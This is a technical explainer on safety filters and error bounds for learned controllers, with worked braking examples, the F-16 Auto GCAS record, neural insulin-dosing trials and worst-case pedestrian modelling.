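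With $\alpha(r) = r/2$, the car may use at most half of its remaining margin per step, so the filter immediately brakes at 2.8 m/s². If the policy keeps proposing acceleration, the filter brakes at 3.7, 4.1 and 4.3 m/s² over the next three steps. The passengers get a smoother stop, and some braking force remains in reserve. However, the filter intervenes earlier and more strongly.

The online problem has one unknown per input, however many state variables there are. In continuous time, if the input enters the dynamics linearly, the problem is a quadratic program, a standard type that computers solve quickly. Finding a valid $b$ in advance is the hard part. When the dynamics are polynomials, software can search for one using sum-of-squares optimisation, but the computation required grows quickly as variables are added. For nonlinear systems in general, engineers have no reliable method, and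 the set they obtain is usually smaller than the largest safe set.

#### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter never computes the large safe set. At every step it looks for a complete plan $u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}$ that begins as close as possible to the policy's proposal and ends somewhere safe:

$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \quad g(x_i) \ge 0, \quad x_T \in \mathcal{S}_f.$$

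The terminal set $\mathcal{S}_f$ is a small invariant set that the engineer works out in advance. For the car, it could be the states in which the car is stopped before the crossing. The filter applies only the first input of the plan, then replans from the new state.

The filter's output depends on the number of planned steps $T$. With five half-second steps, the filter again plans to brake at 0.9 m/s² now and fully afterwards. With four steps, the car can come to rest by the end of the plan only by braking fully from the start, so the filter brakes at 5 m/s² even though there is no emergency yet. With three steps, it finds no plan, although the car is still safe.

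Once a plan exists, another always exists at the next step, because the rest of the old plan still leads to the terminal set and the car can stay there. If the computer fails to find a new plan in time, the car can continue with the old one. The number of unknowns grows in proportion to the number of steps, states and inputs, so this approach can handle many more variables than a grid. The problem is again a quadratic program if the dynamics and constraints are linear, but if the dynamics are nonlinear, a solver may miss a plan that exists.

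Early demonstrations of safety filters often used small or nearly linear systems that stayed well away from their limits. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) therefore uses car racing as a more demanding test.

Model predictive shielding, a variant that needs less computation, simulates one fixed fallback policy instead of searching for the best plan. If the fallback policy could still keep the car safe after the proposed action, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over immediately, which at the crossing means braking at 5 m/s² when 0.9 would have been enough. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such abrupt switching can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares shielding with two related designs by the set of situations in which each filter stays inactive. This measure is useful because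 the filters can all be safe and still differ greatly in how often they interfere.

### What the theorem promises

The three methods support the same theorem. If the system starts in the safe set, the model is correct, and every state in the safe set has a permitted input that keeps the system in the set, then the filtered system never leaves the set, whatever the task policy proposes. The proof is by induction: whenever the state is in the safe set, the filter has such an input available and applies one, so the next state is also in the set.

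The proof doesn't depend on the task policy, which could be a neural network that nobody understands, a human or a random number generator. This is the main advantage of filters for learned systems. Hobbs and colleagues cite the requirement in commercial aviation that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers can't use flight tests to show that a neural network meets this requirement. With a filter, they can concentrate on verifying the filter, the fallback policy and the model, and they don't have to repeat that work when the network is retrained.

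Hobbs and colleagues add that even with a filter, one still needs some confidence in the policy itself. In the crossing example, a policy that always accelerates keeps the car at the edge of the safe set, where a small model error is enough to cause a collision. A better policy would have slowed down earlier, so the filter would not have needed to intervene.

The theorem's conditions are also easy to violate on a real road. Wet brakes make the model wrong, and a pedestrian who steps out closer to the car can suddenly put the car outside the safe set. Bajcsy and Fisac want to extend the construction to chatbots, for which even the safe set is hard to define.

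### When no permitted action exists

Outside the safe set, the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. The solver then returns an error instead of a braking command, and the car's behaviour depends on how the programmer handled that case. A common remedy is a soft constraint, which lets the filter violate the limit by an amount $\varepsilon$ but adds a penalty $\lambda\varepsilon$ to the quantity it minimises.

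The choice of $\lambda$ can determine how hard the car hits someone. Suppose the car is at 8.75 m and 11 m/s, and the policy still proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². With $\lambda = 15$, the softened filter brakes fully. With $\lambda = 5$, it brakes at only 0.9 m/s², because the objective still rewards staying close to the policy's proposal. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems, a large enough penalty gives the same answer as the hard constraint whenever that constraint can be met. Designers therefore have to check that the penalty is large enough.

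A badly chosen barrier function can also leave the car unable to brake hard enough, even from a safe start. Suppose an engineer uses the distance itself, $b = d$, and allows the car to use up half of it per step. The policy's acceleration now passes the check, since it leaves 8.75 m, more than half of the current 14 m. At the next step, the condition requires braking at 9 m/s² or more, but the brakes can deliver only 5 m/s². This happens because the set the function describes is not control invariant under the car's braking limit.

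Constraints can also conflict. An aircraft may have one filter to keep it from hitting the ground and another to keep it inside its permitted airspace, each with a fallback manoeuvre that works on its own. If both dangers arise together, there may be no manoeuvre that avoids both. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may leave its permitted airspace while avoiding the ground. Designing the filters together can produce better manoeuvres, but it takes far more resources.

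Finally, a safe final state may not be obvious. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aeroplane has to keep flying, so its fallback may be to circle in clear air. An insulin pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove a dose once it has been given, so the safety check has to come before the dose and cover the hours in which the insulin acts.

### A filter in service: Auto GCAS

The US Air Force has flown F-16 fighter jets with a safety filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. The unverified policy is the human pilot. The system repeatedly predicts the path of a single recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g, and compares this path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes within a buffer distance of the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and returns control as soon as the aircraft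 is clear. This is essentially model predictive shielding, though the system predates much of the literature on learned controllers.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Airman's *Point of Recovery* (2016), the student would otherwise have died within four seconds.

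#### Why it waits so long

The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. By design, the guarantee does not cover all flight. The system stays inactive during landings and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can also interrupt a manoeuvre, switch the system off, or select a mode with smaller buffers for flying low.

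To avoid interfering, the system has to act later than an alert pilot would. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one early save came "at the very last possible second". In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and angles and started a recovery when they felt they could wait no longer. They then rated the timing and their anxiety. The designers concluded from these results that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which the aircraft would just scrape the ground.

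The filter waits because pilots may disable a system that annoys them. Hobbs and colleagues cite a psychological study in which one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. This is one person's prediction, but the reasoning is sound, since a filter protects nobody while it is off. The theorem leaves out this risk. A larger buffer makes a filter more tolerant of model error but also more likely to interfere, so beyond some point, extra caution can reduce safety.

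The best balance depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person in the way, because a false alarm at worst makes someone take the stairs. Automatic braking in a car falls between the two, because a needless stop can cause a rear-end collision.

#### Its record

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths.

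Both counts come from organisations that developed the system, and each save depends on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious and seconds from the ground, but it may be less certain when the pilot was awake and about to pull up. Still, a dozen apparent rescues are strong evidence that a simple filter can prevent deaths in regular service, and few other methods in the field have such evidence.

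The counts don't give the rate of crashes with and without the system. The program's history shows why rates matter. The system was working by the early 1990s, but the program stopped because of an analysis of accident data. Pete Mapes, an Air Force colonel and physician, reviewed the analysis in 2003 and found that it had no denominators. He told Airman that once he added the flying hours, it became clear that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

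More air forces are adopting the system. The laboratory moved it to the F-35 in 2019, and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, says it will eventually protect more than 3,200 of them. The US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports a contract with Israel to install it on F-16s.

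Taiwan intends to equip all its F-16Vs with Auto GCAS by the end of 2028. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that lawmakers pressed for faster installation after a pilot disappeared off the east coast in January 2026. The air force said that a computer failure could have caused the crash. If it did, Auto GCAS might not have saved him, because the system is designed not to act when a subsystem it relies on has failed.

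## Guarantees when the model or the controller is learned from data

The safety proof for the filter at the crossing is valid, but it assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s². If the road is wet, the car might brake at only 3.5 m/s². The filter still brakes at about 0.91 m/s² for the first half second, which leaves the car 9.1 m from the crossing at 9.55 m/s. That is just enough room to stop at 5 m/s². On the wet road the car needs 13.0 m, so it enters the crossing at about 5.2 m/s (12 mph) with the brakes fully on.

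Giving the filter the correct figure at that moment would not have helped. At 3.5 m/s², stopping from 10 m/s takes 14.3 m, so the car was already outside the safe set when it was 14 m away. It should have slowed to 9.9 m/s or less by that point. On dry roads, however, a cautious figure would make the filter keep more space in front of the car than it needs, such as 57 m instead of 40 m at 20 m/s (45 mph).

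The model assumption therefore needs an error bound that covers the true error without being too wide to be useful. Engineers usually get such bounds from data, and each method relies on an assumption that they cannot fully check using the data.

### Three ways to get an error bound

#### Least squares

Least squares fits the coefficients of a linear model by minimising the sum of the squared prediction errors. An engineer can use it to estimate the unknown $a$ in the one-variable system from the discussion of stability, $x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + u_k + w_k$ with the policy $u_k = -0.5\,x_k$. Suppose she runs the loop for 200 steps and obtains the estimate 1.2. A classical formula quoted in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) gives this estimate a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1 - 0.7^2)/200} \approx 0.05$, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.1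 to 1.3. The policy stabilises the system for every coefficient in this interval, which lies below the 1.5 at which the policy starts to fail. The engineer can therefore claim stability with about 95% confidence.

With several coefficients, collected in a vector $\theta$ with estimate $\hat\theta$, the interval becomes an ellipsoid:

$$(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top Q\,(\theta - \hat\theta) \le c \quad \text{with probability at least } 1 - \delta.$$

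The matrix $Q$ comes from the data, $\delta$ is the failure probability the engineer accepts, and $c$ depends on $\delta$. The ellipsoid is long in directions the data barely cover. For example, if test drivers always braked and steered together, the data would show the combined effect accurately but leave the separate effects uncertain.

To use the bound, Schoellig and colleagues add the effect of the coefficient error to the disturbance. Suppose the constraint is $|x| \le 10$, the noise never exceeds 0.5 and the coefficient is within 0.1 of its estimate. The total disturbance is then at most $0.1 \times 10 + 0.5 = 1.5$. A robust controller can plan a path for the fitted model and use the policy to correct deviations from it. Since the policy shrinks old deviations by 30% per step, they add up to at most $1.5/0.3 = 5$. If the controller keeps the planned path between −5 and 5, the real state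 therefore stays between −10 and 10. This method is called tube-based model predictive control, where the "tube" is the band of possible deviations around the plan. Like a predictive safety filter, it replans at every step.

With 5,000 steps of data, the coefficient error falls to about 0.02 and the tube's half-width from 5 to 2.3, which gives the controller more room. But all of this assumes that the system is linear in the chosen variables and that its coefficients are the same in use as in the tests. A thousand test stops on dry asphalt would give a very precise braking figure, but the wet-road figure would lie far outside the interval, and more stops on the same asphalt would only narrow that interval.

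#### Gaussian processes

When the engineer doesn't know the form of the equations, she can fit a Gaussian process. She chooses a kernel $\kappa(z, z')$, a function that specifies how closely the values at two inputs $z$ and $z'$ should resemble each other. From a list of measurements $y$, the method then predicts a normal distribution at each new input $z$, with mean and variance

$$\mu(z) = k^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad s^2(z) = \kappa(z, z) - k^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k.$$

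Here $K$ contains the kernel values between the measured inputs, $k$ contains those between the measured inputs and $z$, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The posterior variance is small near the data and returns to $\kappa(z, z)$, its value before any measurements, far from the data.

Once the engineer has fixed the kernel and the noise level, the variance depends only on where she measured, not on the measurements $y$, so even a very surprising result leaves the error bar unchanged. In practice she tunes the kernel to the data, which helps, but the error bar still depends mostly on her choice of kernel.

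Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a car on wavy ground, one stretch of which has no measurements. The error band widens over the gap if the kernel is well tuned, but if a kernel parameter is badly chosen, the prediction there is wrong and the band is too narrow to show it. A missing input can also lead to a wrong prediction with a narrow error band. If a Gaussian process predicts braking from speed and tyre temperature, and all its data come from dry roads, this will happen on a wet road when the speed and temperature are similar to those in the data.

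A controller typically plans with the model's mean prediction and tightens each limit by a multiple of the standard deviation. For a single limit and a normal distribution, 99.9% confidence requires a margin of about 3.1 standard deviations. The standard deviation is larger where data are scarce, so the plan stays further from the limit there.

The Gaussian process predicts only one step ahead, so planning over many steps requires using each uncertain prediction as the input to the next. Common methods only approximate how the uncertainty grows, and some ignore the correlation between successive errors, so the 99.9% guarantee also becomes approximate. An alternative is to propagate an ellipsoid from step to step that contains every state the model error allows.

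#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any model, including a neural network that nobody can analyse. Suppose an engineer has 99 test stops that were not used to fit her braking model. She records how far the car overran the predicted stopping point in each test and sorts the 99 overruns from smallest to largest. If the next stop happens under the same circumstances, its overrun is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a probability of at least 95% of being no larger than the 95th recorded overrun. For $n$ stops and an accepted failure probability $\delta$, the bound is the recorded overrun in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$.

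If that overrun is 1.5 m, the filter can subtract it from the margin:

$$b = d - \frac{v^2}{10} - 1.5.$$

At 14 m and 10 m/s, the margin falls from 4 m to 2.5 m, and the filter brakes harder and sooner.

The method needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but the new stop must be statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones. The guarantee also holds only on average across all circumstances. If 5% of stops are on wet roads, the bound can fail on every one of them and still be correct for 95% of stops overall.

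Successive moments of one trip are not interchangeable, because each depends on the last. Engineers can instead treat the whole trip as the unit and record its worst error. But once the controller starts using the bound, it drives differently from the controller that produced the recorded trips. Because of this feedback, even whole trips may no longer be interchangeable.

### A one-in-a-thousand failure across a million trips

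A bound that fails on 0.1% of trips is expected to fail 1,000 times over a million trips, which a company with a large fleet can drive in a short time. Some of these failures will be harmless because nobody is on the crossing.

Guaranteeing a low failure rate requires a lot of data. With conformal prediction, a 0.1% failure rate requires at least 999 recorded trips. If there are exactly 999, the error bound is the largest error among them. A rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 trips.

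The 0.1% could be each trip's independent chance of failure, in which case the fleet will have close to 1,000 failures, spread over many roads and days. It could instead be the $\delta$ in a confidence ellipsoid for a single model that every car uses. Then there is a 99.9% chance that the bound is valid for the entire fleet and a 0.1% chance that it is invalid for every car at once. Both risks appear in papers as "safe with probability 99.9%", but a regulator would probably want to treat them differently.

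### What theory has proved for linear systems

The formula behind the interval of 1.1 to 1.3 is exact only in the limit of infinitely many measurements. For 200 steps, it is a heuristic that usually works well. The goal of finite-sample theory is to prove guarantees for the amount of data the engineer has. Its central quantity is the sample complexity, the number of measurements needed to bring the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, whichever system in a given class is the real one.

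For the simplest case, $x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + w_t$ with $|a| < 1$ and normally distributed noise, Tsiamis and colleagues give a sufficient number of steps:

$$T \ge \max\left\{\, c' \log\frac{1}{\delta},\;\; c\,\frac{1 - a^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta} \,\right\}.$$

The constants $c$ and $c'$ are the same for every system. The first term is a burn-in time, before which the data may be too poor to support any estimate. The second term means that halving the error takes four times as much data, while lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as much.

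The factor $1 - a^2$ is small when $a$ is close to 1, so systems that recover slowly from disturbances are easier to learn. Each disturbance lingers, and the state moves further from zero, which makes the effect of $a$ easier to distinguish from the noise. The most informative experiments therefore let the state move far from zero, which engineers would rather prevent near people.

Similar results hold for systems with many state variables. Tsiamis and colleagues think "a relatively clear and complete picture" has begun to emerge for linear systems whose whole state can be measured. The standard theorem for least squares also requires that the noise affect every state variable directly, that the state not grow exponentially without control inputs, and that the experimenter choose the inputs at random. Random steering is acceptable on a test track, but giving a patient random doses of insulin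 is not, so medical data are usually less informative than the theory requires. If noise and inputs reach some variables only indirectly, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the size of the system in the worst case.

Tsiamis and colleagues acknowledge that the proven constants are also much larger than the classical heuristic would suggest. An engineer therefore often has to choose between a rigorous interval too wide for her controller and a narrow one without a proof. For now, the theory is more useful for showing which systems are hard to learn than for setting the margin in a particular car.

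### Reinforcement learning and what engineers add to it

Model-free reinforcement learning provides no guarantee by itself because it produces no model whose error an engineer could bound. Without that bound, there is no defined set of possible systems to which a theorem could apply.

A better optimiser would not solve this, because the reward itself can favour a policy that causes collisions. Suppose the reward is 1 point for each second saved and −1,000 for a collision. Compared with a policy that never hits anyone, one that saves 0.2 seconds per trip but hits someone on one trip in 10,000 gains 0.2 points and loses 0.1 on average, so the algorithm should choose it. Raising the penalty lowers the collision rate at which the riskier policy still scores higher, but doesn't rule collisions out. Testing may not reveal the problem either, because there is a 90% chance that 1,000 trial trips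 with this policy would include no collision.

#### Shields

The most direct remedy is to add a safety filter, such as a shield, as researchers on insulin control routinely do. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* describes a policy that chooses doses using only the last hour of glucose readings, with a two-part safety design that keeps them within a safe range. In a simulation of an adolescent's day, the controller stopped the insulin when glucose readings were too low. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with model predictive control and a limiter.

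A shield reintroduces the need for a model to predict what a dose will do, and that prediction can be wrong in the same ways as the braking figure. The shield is still worthwhile because a rough model that only has to rule out dangerous doses is easier to validate than a policy that has to find good ones.

#### Learned Lyapunov and barrier functions

Engineers can also train a neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function $V$, or as the barrier function $b$ in a safety filter. The training loss penalises each sampled state where the required condition fails, for example where $V$ does not decrease from one step to the next.

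Passing this test at millions of sampled states does not prove that the states between them also pass. To cover those states, the engineer needs a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. Suppose that $V$ falls by at least 0.1 at every sampled state and that the size of the fall changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. Then $V$ also falls at every state within 0.01 of a sample. Covering a region one unit wide in each direction takes 50 samples per variable, or 2,500 samples for two variables and more than 15 billion for six. Close to the equilibrium, the size of the fall shrinks to zero, so this argument fails there and the engineer needs a separate proof.

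For common activation functions, multiplying the norms of a network's layers gives a valid Lipschitz constant, but this constant can be far too large. Four layers with a norm of 3 each give 81, even if the network's output always changes much more slowly than that as its input changes. Some engineers therefore restrict the norms during training, which makes the network easier to analyse but limits what it can represent.

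#### Verifying the network

Verification software checks a whole box of states at once. It passes the box's bounds through the network layer by layer to bound the output. If these bounds show that the condition holds throughout the box, the box needs no further checking. Otherwise, the software splits the box and tries again, or finds a state at which the condition fails. FOSSIL, one of the tools that Schoellig and colleagues list, trains Lyapunov and barrier networks and formally verifies them.

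The verified systems are still small. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, verified neural controllers for systems such as a drone that moves in a vertical plane, which has six state variables. Verification is quickly getting faster. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, reported verification 40 to 10,000 times faster than with an older logic-based solver. But a humanoid robot with 20 joints has more than 40 state variables, not counting its cameras, and verification tends to get steeply harder with each added variable.

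These proofs also assume the equations of motion are correct, so they still depend on a bound on the model error, for instance the error caused by a gust of wind or a chipped propeller.

### When the controller leaves its data behind

A model fitted to data is most reliable in the states the data cover, but a new controller may take the system into other states. This is called distribution shift, and in a feedback loop the controller can cause it even if the outside world stays the same.

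Errors can build up quickly when a controller learns by imitation. Suppose a network copies an expert driver and makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 in situations the expert encounters. If it always recovered, it would make an average of 0.1 mistakes in a run of 100 steps. But if the first mistake takes the car into a situation the expert never encountered, and the network makes a mistake on every step after that, the average is about 5. Doubling the length of the run almost quadruples this number.

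Optimisation makes the problem worse. A controller that searches thousands of plans for the best one tends to choose plans that look good because the learned model is too optimistic about them. In a safety filter, the fallback policy matters most in an emergency but may have the least data behind it. It depends on full braking, and data from ordinary driving contain little about that because drivers seldom brake as hard as they can.

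An obvious remedy is to estimate the density of the data, $p(x, u)$, and forbid any action for which it is too low. This repeats the mistake of checking only the constraint set: a familiar state can lead inevitably to unfamiliar ones. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, therefore look ahead. Their function satisfies

$$G(x, u) = \max\Big\{ -\log p(x, u),\; \min_{u'} G\big(f(x, u), u'\big) \Big\}.$$

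The value $-\log p$ is high where data are scarce, and $G$ is the highest such value the system will reach if it takes action $u$ now and the best available actions afterwards. The equation has the same form as the Hamilton-Jacobi reachability equation, with familiarity in place of distance from the constraint. If the controller only takes actions with $G$ below a threshold, the system can remain indefinitely among familiar states, where a bound on the model error is more credible.

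The construction is partly circular because the engineer must estimate both $p$ and $f$ from the same limited data. A controller that stays close to its data can also be unsafe. If the data come from aggressive drivers, for example, they contain many near misses, and the controller will have near misses too. Researchers have therefore treated density limits as a complement to safety constraints. When people change their habits in response to a controller, they also shift the data in ways that cannot be predicted from a density estimated on past data.

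### A neural network that doses insulin

The clearest test of a learned controller in people comes from diabetes care. Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia had a predictive controller for insulin pumps, which calculates each dose by solving an optimisation problem. The protocol of their later trial, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), lists three earlier randomised trials of this controller. The team then trained a neural network to reproduce the controller's doses. The training data covered about 4.5 million simulated days of the original controller's operation, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026), a review of seven randomised trials.

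The network was designed to reduce computation. It needs 1.4 milliseconds per dose, compared with 8.3 for the original controller, so it could run on the small processor in a pump. Imitation can also help with safety. If the network's dose never differs from the original's by more than a known amount, an engineer can treat the difference as a small disturbance and design the original controller with enough margin to tolerate it.

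#### The trial

The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes a trial in 15 adults with type 1 diabetes who already used a commercial automated pump. Each spent 20 hours at a hotel with the network in control and 20 hours with the original controller, in random order. According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, staff supervised the sessions, meals and activities were the same in both, and everyone knew which controller was running.

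| | Neural network | Original controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range (70–180 mg/dL) | 86.08% | 87.25% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% |
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 130.0 | 132.3 |

Low blood sugar, or hypoglycaemia, is the more immediate danger because it can cause confusion, seizures and unconsciousness. With either controller, participants spent roughly 20 minutes per session below 70 mg/dL and had no serious adverse events. When the two controllers ran on identical inputs, their doses differed by 0.031 units per hour on average.

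These results are good evidence that the imitation worked, but weak evidence about rare harm. According to the registry entry, the trial was too small to test formally whether the network was as good as the original. Even if the true chance of a serious event were 18% per session, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 15 sessions. A safety margin also depends on the largest difference in dose rather than the average.

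A smaller network from the same university shows why the largest difference matters. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of its doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and none deviated when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. If the pump calculates a dose every five minutes, the remaining 1% comes to about three doses a day. The lack of deviations during low glucose is reassuring, but an excessive dose usually causes harm later, so deviations in the hours before low glucose also matter.

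#### The safety layer

Rodrigues and colleagues report that Kovatchev's team called for rigorous training procedures, regulatory oversight and safety supervision from outside the network. In the trial, the hotel staff provided some of that supervision. Designers of artificial pancreases have long favoured a separate safety module between the controller and the pump. The module acts as a safety filter because it can reduce or stop the insulin regardless of the controller's command.

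Two other trials in the review used such layers. In the trial of PEPPER, which learns to recommend mealtime doses, fixed safety limits constrained about 5% of the recommendations for a typical participant. In a trial by Jacobs and colleagues of a controller that responds to exercise, the safety layer was itself a neural network that predicted low glucose and suspended insulin. A learned predictor may well give earlier warnings than a fixed threshold, but the safety argument must then account for its errors.

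#### Meals that nobody announces

A meal is the largest disturbance an insulin controller normally handles. Injected insulin takes about an hour to reach its full effect, but a sugary meal raises glucose much sooner, so a controller that responds only after glucose rises is already late. MedTech Dive reports that users of most current systems still have to count carbohydrates and dose before eating.

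The hotel trial compared two controllers on the same meals, so it cannot show what happens when the wearer leaves a meal unannounced. Pryor and colleagues tested this more directly with AIDANET, the system that contains the smaller network. Six adults used it at home for a week and their usual pumps for another week. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, the 2025 trial report, gives time in range as 66.4% with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual care. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% with AIDANET and 0.9% with usual care, or about 23 and 13 minutes a day.

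The AIDANET week included one day of carbohydrate counting and one day with a simplified mealtime dose. Time in range was 67.7% without any announcements, 70.5% with the simplified dose and 57.1% with carbohydrate counting. The lower figure for carbohydrate counting is surprising, since more information should not make control worse, but with six people and a single day for each method, chance or an unusual dinner could explain it.

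A trial of an open-source system at a residential camp also found that glucose control was little worse when users didn't announce meals. Sixteen adolescents spent three days in each of three modes: entering exact carbohydrates, announcing meals without amounts, and announcing nothing. *Fully closed-loop systems* reports that average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three. Glucose was below 54 mg/dL slightly more often with exact entries, at 1.05% of the time. However, a camp is a sheltered setting, and three days per mode gave participants little time to eat meals that the system might handle badly.

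Another option is to detect meals automatically. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* compared such a system with a predictive controller without meal detection. Time above range fell by 10.8 percentage points, but the 9.1-point gain in time in range was not statistically significant. After 54.5% of correct detections, the participant or an investigator slightly adjusted the recommended dose, so people were still checking the system. A false detection is more worrying than a missed meal, because the pump would deliver insulin for food the person hasn't eaten.

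#### Larger trials of automated delivery

The evidence for automated insulin delivery in general is much stronger than the evidence for neural controllers. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 65 randomised trials with 3,623 participants, in which automation raised time in range by 11.74%. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 participants and found an increase of about 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. These large benefits come mainly from closing the loop, and provide little evidence about whether to learn the controller from data.

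Even substantial trials record few of the most important events. In *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, 129 people used automated pumps for six months at centres in several countries. The rate of severe hypoglycaemia was 1.82 per 100 patient-years, or roughly one episode in about 65 patient-years of pump use. At that rate, a million users would have about 18,000 episodes a year, but an estimate based on one episode could easily be several times too high or too low.

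The University of Virginia team hopes that its networks will go beyond imitating the original controller and adapt to each wearer's data. An AIDANET trial listed by Tundra Space for May 2026 to April 2027 is due to enrol 50 adults and includes a version that learns their meal patterns. Once a network adapts, its agreement with the original controller no longer limits how far its doses can drift. The wearer's habits also become part of the training data, so if she starts fasting or working night shifts, the controller may predict a dinner she no longer eats.

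## Predicting people and guarding against the worst they might do

In the crossing example the pedestrian was already on the road, so the car only had to stop. Someone standing at the kerb is harder to plan for because she may wait or step out, and the behaviour bound has to include both possibilities. A wide bound leaves the car with few safe actions, so much of the research on predicting people aims to narrow it without making the behaviour assumption false.

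### The pedestrian as an opponent

The strictest design treats an encounter with a person as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The car tries to keep its safety margin $g(x)$ from going negative, and what Bajcsy and Fisac call a "virtual" human adversary tries to make it negative. This adversary covers every possible pedestrian at once, without assuming that any of them want to be hit. The calculation is again Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with the person's worst action in place of the worst disturbance. The person chooses this action from the behaviour bound $\mathcal{A}$ and has the advantage of knowing what the car is about to do.

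If the resulting worst-case margin $R(x)$ is not negative, the car has a policy that keeps it safe whatever the person does within $\mathcal{A}$, even if she is drunk, absorbed in her phone or changing her mind at every step. The designer doesn't need to know what she wants or how likely each action is. No other method can guarantee more with the same bound, because if $R(x) < 0$, some sequence of permitted human actions defeats every policy the car could follow. Adding actions to $\mathcal{A}$ can shrink the safe set but never enlarge it.

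*Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018) surveys decades of observation and shows that pedestrian behavior varies a good deal. In one study it cites, people crossed at an average of 1.49 m/s at zebra crossings and 1.74 m/s at signal-controlled ones. In another, Germans accepted gaps in traffic of 2 to 7 seconds and Indians gaps of 2 to 8. Groups often accept shorter gaps and are less attentive than individuals, and younger pedestrians are less predictable. Many people exceed the average speed, so it cannot serve as a bound. A bound that covers everyone has to allow for a person breaking into a run at any moment.

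### What the worst case costs

Suppose a pedestrian can reach the car's lane in $T$ seconds, at a point $d$ metres ahead of the car. The car travels at speed $v$ and can brake at $a$. If she sets off now, the car can avoid her in two ways:

- It can stop before the point, which requires $d \ge v^2/(2a)$.
- It can keep going and pass the point before she gets there, which requires $d \le vT$.

At distances between $vT$ and $v^2/(2a)$, neither works. A car approaching her from far away has to pass through all of these distances, so it is always safe only if there are none, which means that $v^2/(2a) \le vT$, or

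$$v \le 2aT.$$

If $a = 5$ m/s², the car can go no faster than 10 m/s (22 mph) when a pedestrian needs one second to reach the lane. People waiting at the kerb may be a quarter of a second from the lane, which lowers the limit to 2.5 m/s (less than 6 mph).

This calculation ignores swerving, which might help, but it also ignores reaction delay and the car's length, which make matters worse. A reaction delay uses up part of $T$, and with a delay of a quarter of a second, no speed is safe past people at the kerb. The car's length matters because its rear takes longer to clear the point. For a car 4.5 m long and $T = 1$, the limit falls from 10 m/s to 5 m/s, at which the car can stop before the pedestrian arrives.

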